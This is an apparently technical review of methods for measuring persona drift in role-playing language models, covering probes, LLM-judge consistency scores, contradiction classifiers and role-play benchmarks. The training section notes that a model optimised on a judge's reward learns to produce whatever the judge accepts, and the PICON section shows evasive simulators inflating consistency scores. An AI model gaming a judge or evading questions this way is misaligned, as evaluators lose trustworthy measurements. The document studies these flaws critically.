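Llama 3.3 and Claude Opus 4.1 have almost the same gap, but Llama sounded like a cautious assistant in both conditions, while Opus stated preferences in both. Ding and colleagues regard Opus as an unexplained exception among the Anthropic models, though it may have had little room to fall.

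The filler controls for the amount of text, the layout of the exchanges and the wording of the probe, but not for content. A real session has a subject, a user with a goal, and hours of replies in one model's style. In the 23-model test, a Claude model had written those replies, so GPT-4o received Claude's words as its own past turns and may have imitated them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 23 models has been tested on its own conversations.

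In further tests with Claude Sonnet 5, they shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one. Either change moved the scores by less than 0.02, so the effect doesn't depend on what happened in a particular session. Sonnet 5 scored 0.684 points lower after a real session than with nothing before the probe, but only 0.200 lower than after meaningless placeholder text. If the two comparisons cover the same answers, the placeholder text alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points. Researchers who compared late answers only with a fresh chat would have attributed the whole 0.684-point drop to the session's content.

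The gap also appears early, so most of it looks more like a quick reaction to the kind of conversation than gradual persona drift. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 0.68 after one message of the real session. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.04 after five messages and 0.68 after 25. When Ding and colleagues followed Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first measurement and then shrank slightly.

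The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Over the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's average gap was +0.165 with the main judge, but the lowest average among five judges was −0.116, and their combined estimate was +0.037 on a scale of 0 to 3. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked, and all five found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models, whose gaps ranged from +0.01 for GPT-6 Astra to +1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

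Small samples were also a problem. With GPT-5 as judge and five answers in each condition, Haiku 4.5 appeared to become more like the standard assistant after the real session (−0.20). With 125 answers in each condition, the gap was in the opposite direction (+0.82). Some of GPT-5's earlier verdicts had also been truncated.

Copying a conversation prevents a probe from affecting later turns, but the probe's wording can still affect the answer. Each probe began with an instruction to set the coding task aside. When Ding and colleagues removed that instruction, Sonnet 4.5's score after the real session rose from 0.66 to 0.92, but the gap hardly changed, going from about 1.1 to 1.18. The filler control largely cancelled out the effect of the wording, which had changed the scores on both sides of the comparison. Another control used questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" and produced a gap of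 zero in 21 of 22 models, but it was less demanding because such questions give a model little opportunity to show any character.

### A placebo for the restoring prompt

A reminder might raise the score even if the persona had not faded. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, which stated that the model was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and then gave an example of answering a request with only a computer command. For comparison, they inserted placebo exchanges that had the same structure but did not mention a persona, including one that asked for unit conversions.

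Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with nothing inserted, 2.00 after a placebo about converting kilometres to metres, and 2.91 after the reminder. The placebo alone therefore produced a third of the reminder's improvement. In a separate test of strict output formats, the model complied 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% after the reminder and 89.4% after the placebo, so the reminder's persona text made no measurable difference to compliance.

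The rest of the improvement on the identity probes arises because the reminder gives the model the answer that the judge rewards. It denies that the model has aesthetic preferences, and one of the probes asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. The reminder also raised scores in models that had not drifted. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after the filler but 2.77 with the reminder, so its new answers were further from its usual ones than its supposedly drifted answers were. Ding and colleagues accept that the reminder acts as a general reset and is not a specific cure for drift.

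### Distance from the first answer

Baselines and fillers both require a second set of answers from the model in another condition. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between a client with a persona and an adviser, compare the character only with itself. They ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts, and ask the same questions again at later turns. A program turns the answers into embeddings and computes

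Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ the answer at turn t, E the embedding, and cos the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The result is 0 when they point in the same direction and increases as they diverge. This needs no judge and no list of correct traits, so it works for any character. By the same token, it cannot detect a character that was wrong from the start, and it gives no indication of what the character is turning into.

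Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of presenting the conversation to the client. One was the usual format for chat history, and the other labeled each message as the client's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the labels reduced drift in the answers about emotion by 0.042, or 0.75 standard deviations. With DeepSeek-V3.2, drift in the answers about motivation fell by only 0.006, too little to distinguish from chance.

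It is hard to know whether 0.042 is a lot. In the same comparison, human annotators looked for echoing, in which a speaker slips into its partner's role. They found it in 82% of the GPT-4o-mini conversations with the usual format and in none with the new labels, while the average distance changed by a few hundredths. The client may have stated its worries correctly when asked, even in conversations where it had started talking like an adviser. The distances would be easier to interpret alongside the distance between repeated first answers from one character and the distance between the answers of two different characters.

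### When the topic changes and the character does not

Suppose Ruth spends fifty rounds filling in a pension form and is as curt at the end as at the beginning. Before the conversation, she answers a probe about what worries her with "My hip. The stairs." Afterwards, she answers the same probe with "That form." By Luo and Laban's formula she has drifted, because the subject of her answer has changed. If she had instead replied, "My hip and the stairs, but thank you so much for asking!", the distance between her answers might well have been smaller, even though she would have been out of character.

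Ratings of her lines would probably fall as well. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave their judge a knowledge rubric that penalizes omissions as well as contradictions, and Ruth has little reason to mention her years at sea when asked about line 14 of a form. Their personality probes are less vulnerable, since the questions and target scores stay the same. But Ruth may illustrate her answers with whatever she has just been doing, and describing how she patiently completed paperwork could raise her conscientiousness score.

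In the coding sessions, the drift gap can include ordinary memory of the conversation. One of the five main probes is "Have you ever debugged a really frustrating problem?" After a real session, the model could truthfully describe the bug it had just spent an hour on, and the judge would probably score this as a departure from the assistant persona. After the filler, it has no such bug to describe. Memory of a bug can't account for the whole effect, because Sonnet 4.5 also showed a gap of 0.62 after a session of document work without coding.

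Only the guessing game is nearly immune, because its probe allows just ten answers. That limit also means the probe would not detect a complete change in Ruth's temper.

To measure the effect of topic, a researcher can take one character through two equally long conversations on different subjects, copy both at the same round and ask both copies the same questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues came close to this design by using two kinds of conversation. Answers about the characters' background and expertise got worse after a hundred rounds about recipes and travel plans, but also after a hundred rounds of an interview, so a change of topic probably doesn't explain the decline.

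## Scoring each turn with a language-model judge

A probe shows how a character answers a test question, but a user sees only the lines the character writes in the conversation. Rating all of those lines by hand is slow, so researchers have long used programs instead. The early ones were classifiers that read two sentences and assigned one of a few fixed labels to the relation between them.

### Contradiction classifiers

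The labels come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied this task to characters in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*. They took human-written persona descriptions and chat lines, and reduced the main fact in a sentence to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog). Two sentences with the same triple entail each other, while two that differ in a key part, such as "short" and "tall", contradict each other. Their notion of contradiction is broader than logical contradiction and covers any two lines that the same persona is unlikely to say both of, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor".

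Their best classifier labeled 92% of the test pairs correctly. Another labeled 90% correctly after training on these dialogue pairs, but only 47% after training on an older collection based on image captions. A classifier may therefore work poorly on text unlike its training data.

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, studied contradictions in whole dialogues rather than sentence pairs. They asked people to continue existing chats so that the last line contradicted something earlier, and trained two kinds of classifier on the results. One took the whole history as a single block of text. The other compared the last line with each of the same speaker's earlier lines and kept the highest probability of contradiction.

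The whole-history classifier did better than the pairwise one on the standard test. But when Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier line that caused the contradiction, the whole-history classifier usually still reported one. It was right only 34.4% of the time, against 78.4% for the pairwise classifier.

Contradictions were rare in ordinary chats with bots (381 in 8,933 utterances). Even the pairwise classifier was right about only 24% of the lines it flagged, though it found 74% of the contradictions.

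Checking pairs of sentences for contradictions also works poorly for much of what makes a character. Welleck and colleagues assume that every contradiction lies within a single pair, which excludes any that depends on three sentences. A line can also be out of character without contradicting any fact about the speaker, as when Ruth Calder says "What a lovely question!" An LLM judge can read the whole description, follow instructions about what to look for and give a reason, and it needs no labeled pairs for training. Abdulhai and colleagues chose a judge because they expected classifiers to miss subtle contradictions, though they report no direct comparison. Classifiers are still in use, and *MoCoRP* (2025) lists several later systems that use labeled pairs to make characters more consistent.

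### Three scores from one judge

Abdulhai and colleagues compute three scores from yes-or-no verdicts. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge labels y consistent with x, and 0 otherwise. P is the persona description, and r₁ to r_T are the character's lines. The partner's lines receive no score.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ), for t = 1, …, T

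The judge receives the character description and one line of dialogue, without the surrounding conversation. It has to state the intention behind the line, explain in one sentence whether the line fits the description, and then answer YES if there is a contradiction or NO if there isn't.

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the character's earlier ones:

C = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t = 2, …, T

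The minimum runs over all earlier lines, so a conflict with any one of them reduces the value for the line being scored to 0. It serves the same purpose as the highest contradiction probability in Nie and colleagues' classifier. The judge does not see the description for this score.

Q&A consistency uses K questions about the persona, put to the character after each of its lines:

C = (1/(T × K)) × Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), over all lines t and questions k

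Here aₖ is the correct answer to question k, and âₜₖ is the character's answer after line t. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description and later grades the answers. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 0.2. The character has the conversation and its description in context when it answers, so it can look up many of the facts.

### One dialogue, three results

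The table applies the scores to five lines by Ruth in an invented conversation. To keep the sums short, it uses only two questions: what her job was and whether she would let a stranger carry her shopping.

| Ruth's line | Fits the description | Fits her earlier lines | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thirty-one years below deck. What's it to you?" | 1 | – | 2 of 2 |
| "My brother in Leith rings on Sundays. That's plenty." | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
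| "I was an only child. Liked the quiet." | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| "What a lovely question! Engines are such fun!" | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "Ask me anything, my dear! I'd be thrilled!" | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| **Score** | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

Only the line-to-line score reflects the contradiction about Ruth's brother, but it doesn't reflect her change of manner, because being cheerful doesn't contradict anything she has said. On the questions, Ruth gets her job right every time and says only at the end that she would hand her shopping to a stranger. An average of the three scores, 0.75, would hide that they respond to different faults.

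The line-to-line score also counts the contradiction against the later line, although the earlier line about the brother may have been the mistake. Once both statements are in the conversation, any further claim about siblings must conflict with one of them, so one mistake can lower the score several times.

Some researchers instead ask the judge for a single rating of the whole dialogue. The rubric in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) runs from 5 for no drift to 1 for a character that could be any chat user, with a 2 when "Multiple turns read like a different person". Ruth would probably get a 2. A judge that reads the lines in order can notice patterns it would miss by scoring each one separately, but a single rating doesn't show when the change began. The rubric also allows at most one minor mismatch for a 4, regardless of length, so a longer dialogue has more chances to lose marks.

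### Why pairwise scores fall with length

The line-to-line formula has the same weakness, and here it is possible to calculate the size of the effect. As an illustration, suppose that a character never contradicts itself, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of pairs, each independently of the others. The second line has one earlier line to conflict with and passes with probability 0.99. The third has two and passes with probability 0.99². Line t therefore passes with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, and the expected score is the average of these probabilities:

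E[C] = (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵀ⁻¹) / (T − 1) = 0.99 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ⁻¹) / (0.01 × (T − 1))

| Lines by the character | Chance that the last line passes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A perfectly consistent character would appear to drift from 0.95 to 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to real contradictions. A character with a constant 1% chance of contradicting any given earlier line will score lower in longer conversations because there are more lines to contradict.

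An error rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 compared 327 answers by simulated customers with their persona descriptions and marked 20, or 6.1%, as conflicts. A manual review found that all 20 were false alarms, many of them about details the description left out. Claude could at least label an answer neutral, whereas the judge used by Abdulhai and colleagues had to answer yes or no.

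The assumption that the judge's errors are independent is the less plausible one. A judge that misreads a line may flag it against several earlier lines, and when errors cluster this way, fewer lines fail than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either all of a line's pairs or none, the expected score stays at 0.99 at every length. Comparing each line with a fixed number of earlier ones, say five chosen at random, would remove most of the effect of length.

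To save computing time, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the judge the whole history at once instead of one pair of lines at a time, and had it list the lines that conflicted with the new one. With this method, the judge may flag more false conflicts as the history grows, or it may miss more real ones, which would raise the score.

In experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues, two of the three models had higher line-to-line scores but lower prompt-to-line scores as the conversations got longer. The researchers suggest that lines that depart from the persona still agree with each other. One of their sample conversations fits this explanation. Deborah, a community worker from West Virginia, repeats her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth in three successive lines, though her description doesn't mention the city. The judge marked all three lines as inconsistent with the description, but they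 could hardly contradict each other.

### Scores for three small models

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks. In open conversation, the model played a character with a detailed life story who chatted with a stranger. In education, it played a student with one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories, and another model taught it about a set topic. In the mental health task, it played a patient talking to a therapist. Conversations had 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns across both speakers, so the tested model wrote between 5 and 30 turns. The judge was the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

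| Task | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Llama | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| | Gemma | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| | Mistral | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |
| Education | Llama | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| | Gemma | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| | Mistral | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Mental health | Llama | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| | Gemma | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
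| | Mistral | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |

The choice of score changes which model looks best. In open conversation, Llama ranks last on prompt-to-line consistency and first on line-to-line consistency, and these ranks reverse when it plays a student. Llama's line-to-line score as a patient is 0.681, a clear exception to Abdulhai and colleagues' description of these scores as uniformly high.

Larger models also had trouble staying consistent as therapy patients. In a smaller test of 30 conversations, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.974 on prompt-to-line consistency in open conversation but 0.639 as a patient, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.989 and 0.459. In the Llama tests, the same model produced and judged the lines.

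Each score is an average over a whole conversation, which hides how far a character has drifted by the end. Llama's prompt-to-line score as a patient fell from 0.638 in conversations of 40 turns to 0.571 in those of 60. If the first 40 turns scored about the same in both, the patient's last ten lines in the longer conversations must have averaged only about 0.44. But the student's score hardly changed with length, and in open conversation Llama's score rose from 0.488 at 10 turns to 0.714 at 60.

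The setup may also have hidden some drift. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded the models to stay in their roles and regenerated replies when a model stopped playing its role, so the judge never scored some of the worst lapses.

### What the judge accepts

The sample conversations show how an inconsistent line can pass when the judge reads it alone. One character, Ethan, is a sustainability coordinator at a brewery in Wisconsin. He claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work for a search-and-rescue organization, and the judge marks this as a contradiction. Two lines later, he says he has worked with "the non-profit" for over five years. The judge accepts this as something an environmentalist would say, because the line alone doesn't show which organization he means.

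Vague lines score well for the same reason. In each of her five lines, Anaís, a social work student from Chicago, says in some way that food connects people, and she scores a perfect 1.0. She is talking to a chef and may have picked up the subject from him.

Some verdicts contradict the judge's explanations. One student, who likes to connect ideas across subjects, asks how Zeus relates to Greek tragedy, justice and philosophy. The judge writes in all five explanations that the question suits this learning style, but three times it answers YES, which means a contradiction, and the student scores 0.4. Another student is supposed to propose practical case studies but only comments on Napoleon's character. The judge writes in three of five explanations that this is a contradiction, yet the student scores 1.0.

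In the therapy samples, YES means that a line is consistent, but in the published prompt it means that a line is inconsistent. Anyone who reuses the method should check a few verdicts against the judge's explanations before counting them. Abdulhai and colleagues included these conversations as illustrations, so the samples can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

### Agreement with people

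To validate the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues showed thirty people 75 lines, each with the persona description and the conversation so far. The participants rated consistency from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as consistent. The judge agreed with them as follows:

| Task | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 74.55% | 94.32% | 49.60% |
| Education | 90.00% | 89.77% | 71.86% |
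| Mental health | 88.18% | 89.77% | 78.18% |

For Q&A in open conversation, the judge and the participants agreed no more than half the time. The kappa reported for the same entry is 0.504, which cannot describe the same comparison. With two possible verdicts, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) is zero or below whenever agreement is 50% or less. The reported kappa may also include agreement among the participants.

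The paper's text and tables report different agreement figures. Average agreement between the judge and people is 76.73% in the text and 80.03% in the table, and the nine entries above have a mean of 80.7%. Average agreement between people is 69.16% in the text and 72.91% in the table. The kappas differ more, at 0.400 in the text and 0.552 in the tables for the judge, and 0.063 and 0.303 for people.

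On either set of figures, the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable than human raters. Whether this follows depends on how they made the comparison, which they describe as a check against human consensus. Suppose each person matches the majority view 84% of the time, independently of the others. Two people will then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases, close to the observed figure. A judge that matched the majority 80% of the time would exceed that 73%, but it would still match the majority less often than the average person does.

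They chose prompt-to-line consistency for training, partly because they considered it closest to human judgment. The agreement percentages do not support that view, since line-to-line agreement is higher in two tasks and almost the same in the third. However, high agreement is easier to reach on the line-to-line score because nearly every line passes. In open conversation, a judge that called every line consistent would have differed from the actual judge in at most a tenth of cases.

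### Training on the score

A score that needs no human rater can also serve as a training reward. Abdulhai and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the conversations they had collected from all three models. They then used the prompt-to-line verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward lines more likely.

| Task | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Relative gain |
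|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The percentages compare the final model with the original. In open conversation, almost the whole gain came from imitation, perhaps because the training data included Mistral's conversations, which had scored 0.955. Reinforcement learning produced the gains in the other two tasks, but in therapy the trained patient's score still fell from 0.953 at 10 turns to 0.877 at 60.

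Llama 3.1 70B both supplied the reward and scored the result. A model trained this way learns to write whatever the judge accepts, including lines the judge accepts by mistake. If vague remarks about food and community pass, the model can raise its score by making more of them. The test conversations also reused existing personas, so the gains may be smaller for new characters.

Nie and colleagues had already shown that a detector's results can differ greatly from human judgments. They had a chatbot generate 40 possible replies and used their classifier to choose one that it did not flag as a contradiction. The contradiction rate measured by the classifier fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, while the rate measured by people fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Nie and colleagues warned that the automatic figure was too optimistic.

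Using a second scorer reduces the problem. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also trained a dialogue model with a contradiction classifier as part of the reward, but they evaluated it with a different classifier and with human raters. Two classifiers can still miss the same contradictions if they learned from similar examples.

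Abdulhai and colleagues report that human evaluation also supports their gains. Of the 75 lines people rated, 30 came from the trained models, ten for each task. The published agreement figures do not separate these from the other 45, and there is no human score for the model before and after training. The human ratings therefore give some evidence about the judge's accuracy, but they don't show how much of the rise from 0.657 to 0.904 a person would notice.

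A different judge, GPT-4o mini, rated other qualities of the trained models in ten conversations per task. The patients scored 85% for clarity but only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. The original model has no ratings for comparison, so training may not have caused the low scores. Still, the low scores fit the concern about safe but empty replies, as does the trained simulator's evasiveness when Kim and colleagues interrogated it.

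### Characters with a reason to change

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat identity as fixed and may penalize justified changes in tone or opinion. For example, one of their patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes the therapist off for four lines, then admits in the fifth, "I'm afraid of getting exposed, I guess." The judge marks him inconsistent because the remark is too vulnerable.

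The therapist's instructions were to push gently past surface-level answers and encourage the patient to go deeper. The judge marked Henry down for responding to this encouragement, and training on such verdicts would reward a Henry who never opens up. A trainee therapist who practiced on that Henry would get the same reaction to good and bad questions.

The human raters saw the therapist's questions, but the prompt-to-line judge did not. Scoring each line with and without the preceding conversation would show how many lines fail only when the judge can't see that conversation. People could then check only the lines where the two verdicts differ.

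## Role-play benchmarks and chained interrogation

Abdulhai and colleagues scored conversations generated by the models under test, so a team that repeats the experiment with other models will score different conversations. A role-play benchmark reduces this problem by fixing the characters, questions, rubric and scorer in advance. Anyone can then run a new model on the same material and compare it with published scores. However, the questions can't be changed to follow up a suspicious answer. If Ruth Calder claims to have served on a ship that never existed, the next question will be the same as if she had told the truth.

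### What five benchmarks score

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, built RoleBench from 100 characters in film and television scripts and more than 23,000 instructions. In one item, Hannibal Lecter has to give the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. The reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote, opens with "Three, my dear. The list contains an apple, a banana and a cherry" and continues with nine words in praise of the fruit. The benchmark's main score is Rouge-L, which looks for the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is

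Rouge-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of that series, and m and n are the numbers of words in the two answers. Suppose one model replies, "The list contains an apple, a banana and a cherry." All ten words match, and the score is 20/32, or 0.63. Another replies, "Three, Clarice. One does hope you can count without my help." Only "Three" and "my" match, so it scores 4/33, or 0.12, although it sounds far more like Lecter.

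Wang and colleagues compute this overlap with three kinds of reference: plain answers to test accuracy, in-character answers to test style, and answers about the character's story to test knowledge. Experts who reviewed a sample of these references found that only 77% fully captured the character's style, personality and knowledge. None of the three scores compares two answers by the same character, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is for single exchanges.

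*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) also uses single exchanges in its benchmark, RPEval, so that a program can do all the scoring. In one item, the model plays a monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125, and a visitor asks who directed the film *Inception*. The reply scores 0 if it contains knowledge the monk could not have, and 1 otherwise. GPT-4o answered in the monk's voice that the director was Christopher Nolan, and scored 0.

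GPT-4o passed only 5.81% of these items, against 59.75% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48.13% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Limited knowledge may have helped the small model, since a model cannot reveal the director's name if it never learned it. These items also have a large effect on the overall score, because the published averages weight the three categories equally even though these items make up only 241 of the 9,018 scenarios. The other two categories ask for an emotion or a yes-or-no decision. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 17.8 points on that average, but would lead by about 2 points if every scenario counted equally.

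*CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a character profile and part of a dialogue from a Chinese novel or script, and asks for the character's next line. It uses "consistency" in two senses. Conversational consistency means that the line does not contradict the character's earlier ones. Character consistency combines five scores for how well the line fits the character's knowledge, behavior and way of speaking. A model trained on 12 annotators' ratings gives each score on a five-point scale. GPT-4 ranks sixth of 15 models for character consistency when the trained model does the scoring, but first when GPT-4 does.

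*RoleMRC*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), tests whether a character respects the limits of its knowledge. For Jessica Thompson, a local business owner, it treats a question about resilience as within her expertise and converting Fahrenheit to Celsius as outside it. A search program chose the conversion question because it was the least related to her profile, though many business owners can convert temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo gives a reply 1 if it follows the rule for that item, such as declining politely in the character's voice, and 0 otherwise. In some two-turn items, the user insists on an answer after the character has refused. The character should refuse again if the text it was given doesn't contain the answer, but should try to answer if the topic is merely outside its expertise.

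PersonaGym, which Samuel and colleagues released in 2024, has 200 personas and 10,000 questions. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), its persona-consistency task checks whether answers to direct questions match the persona's known attributes. Four other tasks cover the character's choices, its reasons for them, its speech habits and its avoidance of toxic language. That report and *Beyond Recall* (2026) both describe PersonaGym as a multi-turn test, but Kim and colleagues class its questions as independent of each other. *PsyAgent* (2026), which ran the full benchmark, used question files prepared in advance for each persona, so no question could depend on an earlier answer. Average scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.51 out of 5 across ten models, and *Beyond Recall* notes that GPT-4.1 tied with the far less capable LLaMA-3-8B. Given that tie,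 the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect gradual drift.

| Benchmark | The model responds to | Consistent means | Scorer | Change across turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBench | One instruction | Similar wording to a reference answer | Rouge-L | Not measured |
| CharacterEval | A dialogue from a book or script | No contradiction, and a good fit with the character | Trained model, 1 to 5 | Compared by stage for four models |
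| PersonaGym | Prepared questions | Answers match the persona's attributes | LLM judges, 1 to 5 | Not measured |
| RPEval | One message | No knowledge the character couldn't have | Program, 0 or 1 | Not measured |
| RoleMRC | Mostly one or two messages | Right style and limits of knowledge | LLM judge, 0 or 1 | Only the response to a repeated request |

CharacterEval comes closest to measuring drift. Tu and colleagues compared lines from different stages of the conversations and found that most of the four models did worse later on, while InternLM-20B held steady. But the conversations averaged only 9.28 turns, and the late lines were different test items from the early ones, so they may have been harder. The earlier dialogue also came from the book, so the models never had to stay consistent with their own mistakes.

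### Longer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use more material, but not always longer conversations. *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue with 80 characters, or about 100 rounds per character, but these need not belong to a single conversation. CharacterArena, a benchmark used in *CPO* (2025), pits two models against each other in 15-turn simulations and compares the resulting dialogues. The model that role-plays better over the whole dialogue can win even if it has drifted out of character.

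*RoleBreak* (2026) is better suited to measuring change. It covers spoken role-play with 310 roles and 6,688 turns, or about 22 turns per role. Later turns can depend on facts or promises from earlier ones, and some are designed to put pressure on the role's constraints. Each turn has its own criteria, so researchers can see where a character fails. They would still need to show that the late turns were no harder than the early ones, which is difficult when the late turns are meant to test memory. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions at every cut.

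Another approach is to count faults. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a benchmark that generates conversations through self-play and deducts points for breaks in character and logical errors. The reasoning is that faults can be identified objectively, whereas good role-play is a matter of taste. As evidence for the scores, the report cites their strong correlation with user engagement, but users may also enjoy a character that has drifted.

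*PHASE-Tree* (2026) introduces LongEvoRoleBench, which tests whether a model's portrayal of a character changes as the character does in long-running stories such as *Friends*, *The Office* and the Harry Potter books. The model has to write a character's next line at a given point in the story, after relationships and feelings have developed over several seasons or books. A fixed profile would be the wrong standard for this task, because a model could match it by playing Harry Potter as an eleven-year-old in every book. Four collections of short dialogues, which lack this long-term development, serve as a control.

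### Fifty questions and a retest

In PICON, Kim and colleagues instead fixed the procedure and let a model write most of the questions during the session. The idea comes from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, which describes three ways to expose a false identity: ask follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, check the answers against outside facts, and ask for the same story again.

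1. The character answers ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, in random order. They cover matters such as year of birth, children, education and whether the family saved money in the past year.
2. GPT-5 asks 40 follow-up questions of no more than 15 words. Its instructions tell it to assume that the identity is invented and to press for names. A character who claims to have a job might have to name the company, then the manager, the office and the route to work.
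3. GPT-5.1 picks out names and facts that can be checked, and the system searches the web for them. If a character mentions teaching a course called CS 161 at Berkeley, the system finds a course with that name and asks whether it is the right one.
4. The system asks the first ten questions again.

A final model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the transcript. It compares each answer with the whole history, so it can find contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined. For example, one character named her spouse, later said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and finally said the marriage took place in 2018.

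### How the formulas penalize evasion

Internal consistency combines two rates. Cooperativeness is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer:

S_coop = (number of substantive answers) / T

where T is the number of turns, normally 50. The non-contradiction rate is

S_nc = 1 − (number of answers that contradict an earlier one) / (T − t*)

where t* is the turn with the first substantive answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

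IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

Suppose a character gives substantive answers to 60% of the questions, a cooperativeness of 0.60, and has a non-contradiction rate of 0.95. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / 1.55, or about 0.74. If only non-contradiction counted, it would score 0.95, and it could reach 1 by answering "I'd rather not say" to everything after its first answer. The harmonic mean prevents such evasion from scoring well because it stays close to the lower rate. With a cooperativeness of only 0.10, the same character would score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53.

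Evasion also inflates the non-contradiction rate, because the denominator includes evasive turns. Abdulhai and colleagues' trained simulator had a slightly higher rate than people (0.96 against 0.94), although it gave substantive answers to only 20% of the questions, compared with 86% for people. If contradictions occurred only in substantive answers, the simulator contradicted itself in roughly one in five of those answers, and people in about one in fourteen. That assumption is only approximately true, because an irrelevant reply can also contain a contradiction.

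External consistency uses the same kind of mean. Coverage, c, is the share of turns with at least one claim that the system could look up. For each turn with claims that the character confirmed, the system computes the share that the web evidence did not refute, and p is the average of these shares:

EC = 2pc / (p + c)

The system checks claims about the outside world, such as whether a company exists or a stadium is in a particular city, but not whether the character ever worked at that company. Claims that the character disowns at the confirmation stage don't count, which gives evasive characters another way to avoid errors. The trained simulator disowned 69% of its claims, compared with 18% for people, and none of the claims it confirmed were refuted.

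Retest consistency needs no such correction:

RC = (number of matching answers) / 10

### Eight groups and 63 people

Kim and colleagues interrogated ten characters from each of eight groups. Three of the groups were Character.ai and two models trained further for role-play, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM (the simulator from Abdulhai and colleagues). The other five supply a character through instructions or retrieved text, and all ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One of these, Twin 2K 500, imitates real people using their answers to more than 500 questions. "Descriptive Persona" below is the most detailed type of character from a 2025 study of generated personas.

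| Group | Internal | External | Retest | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
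| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
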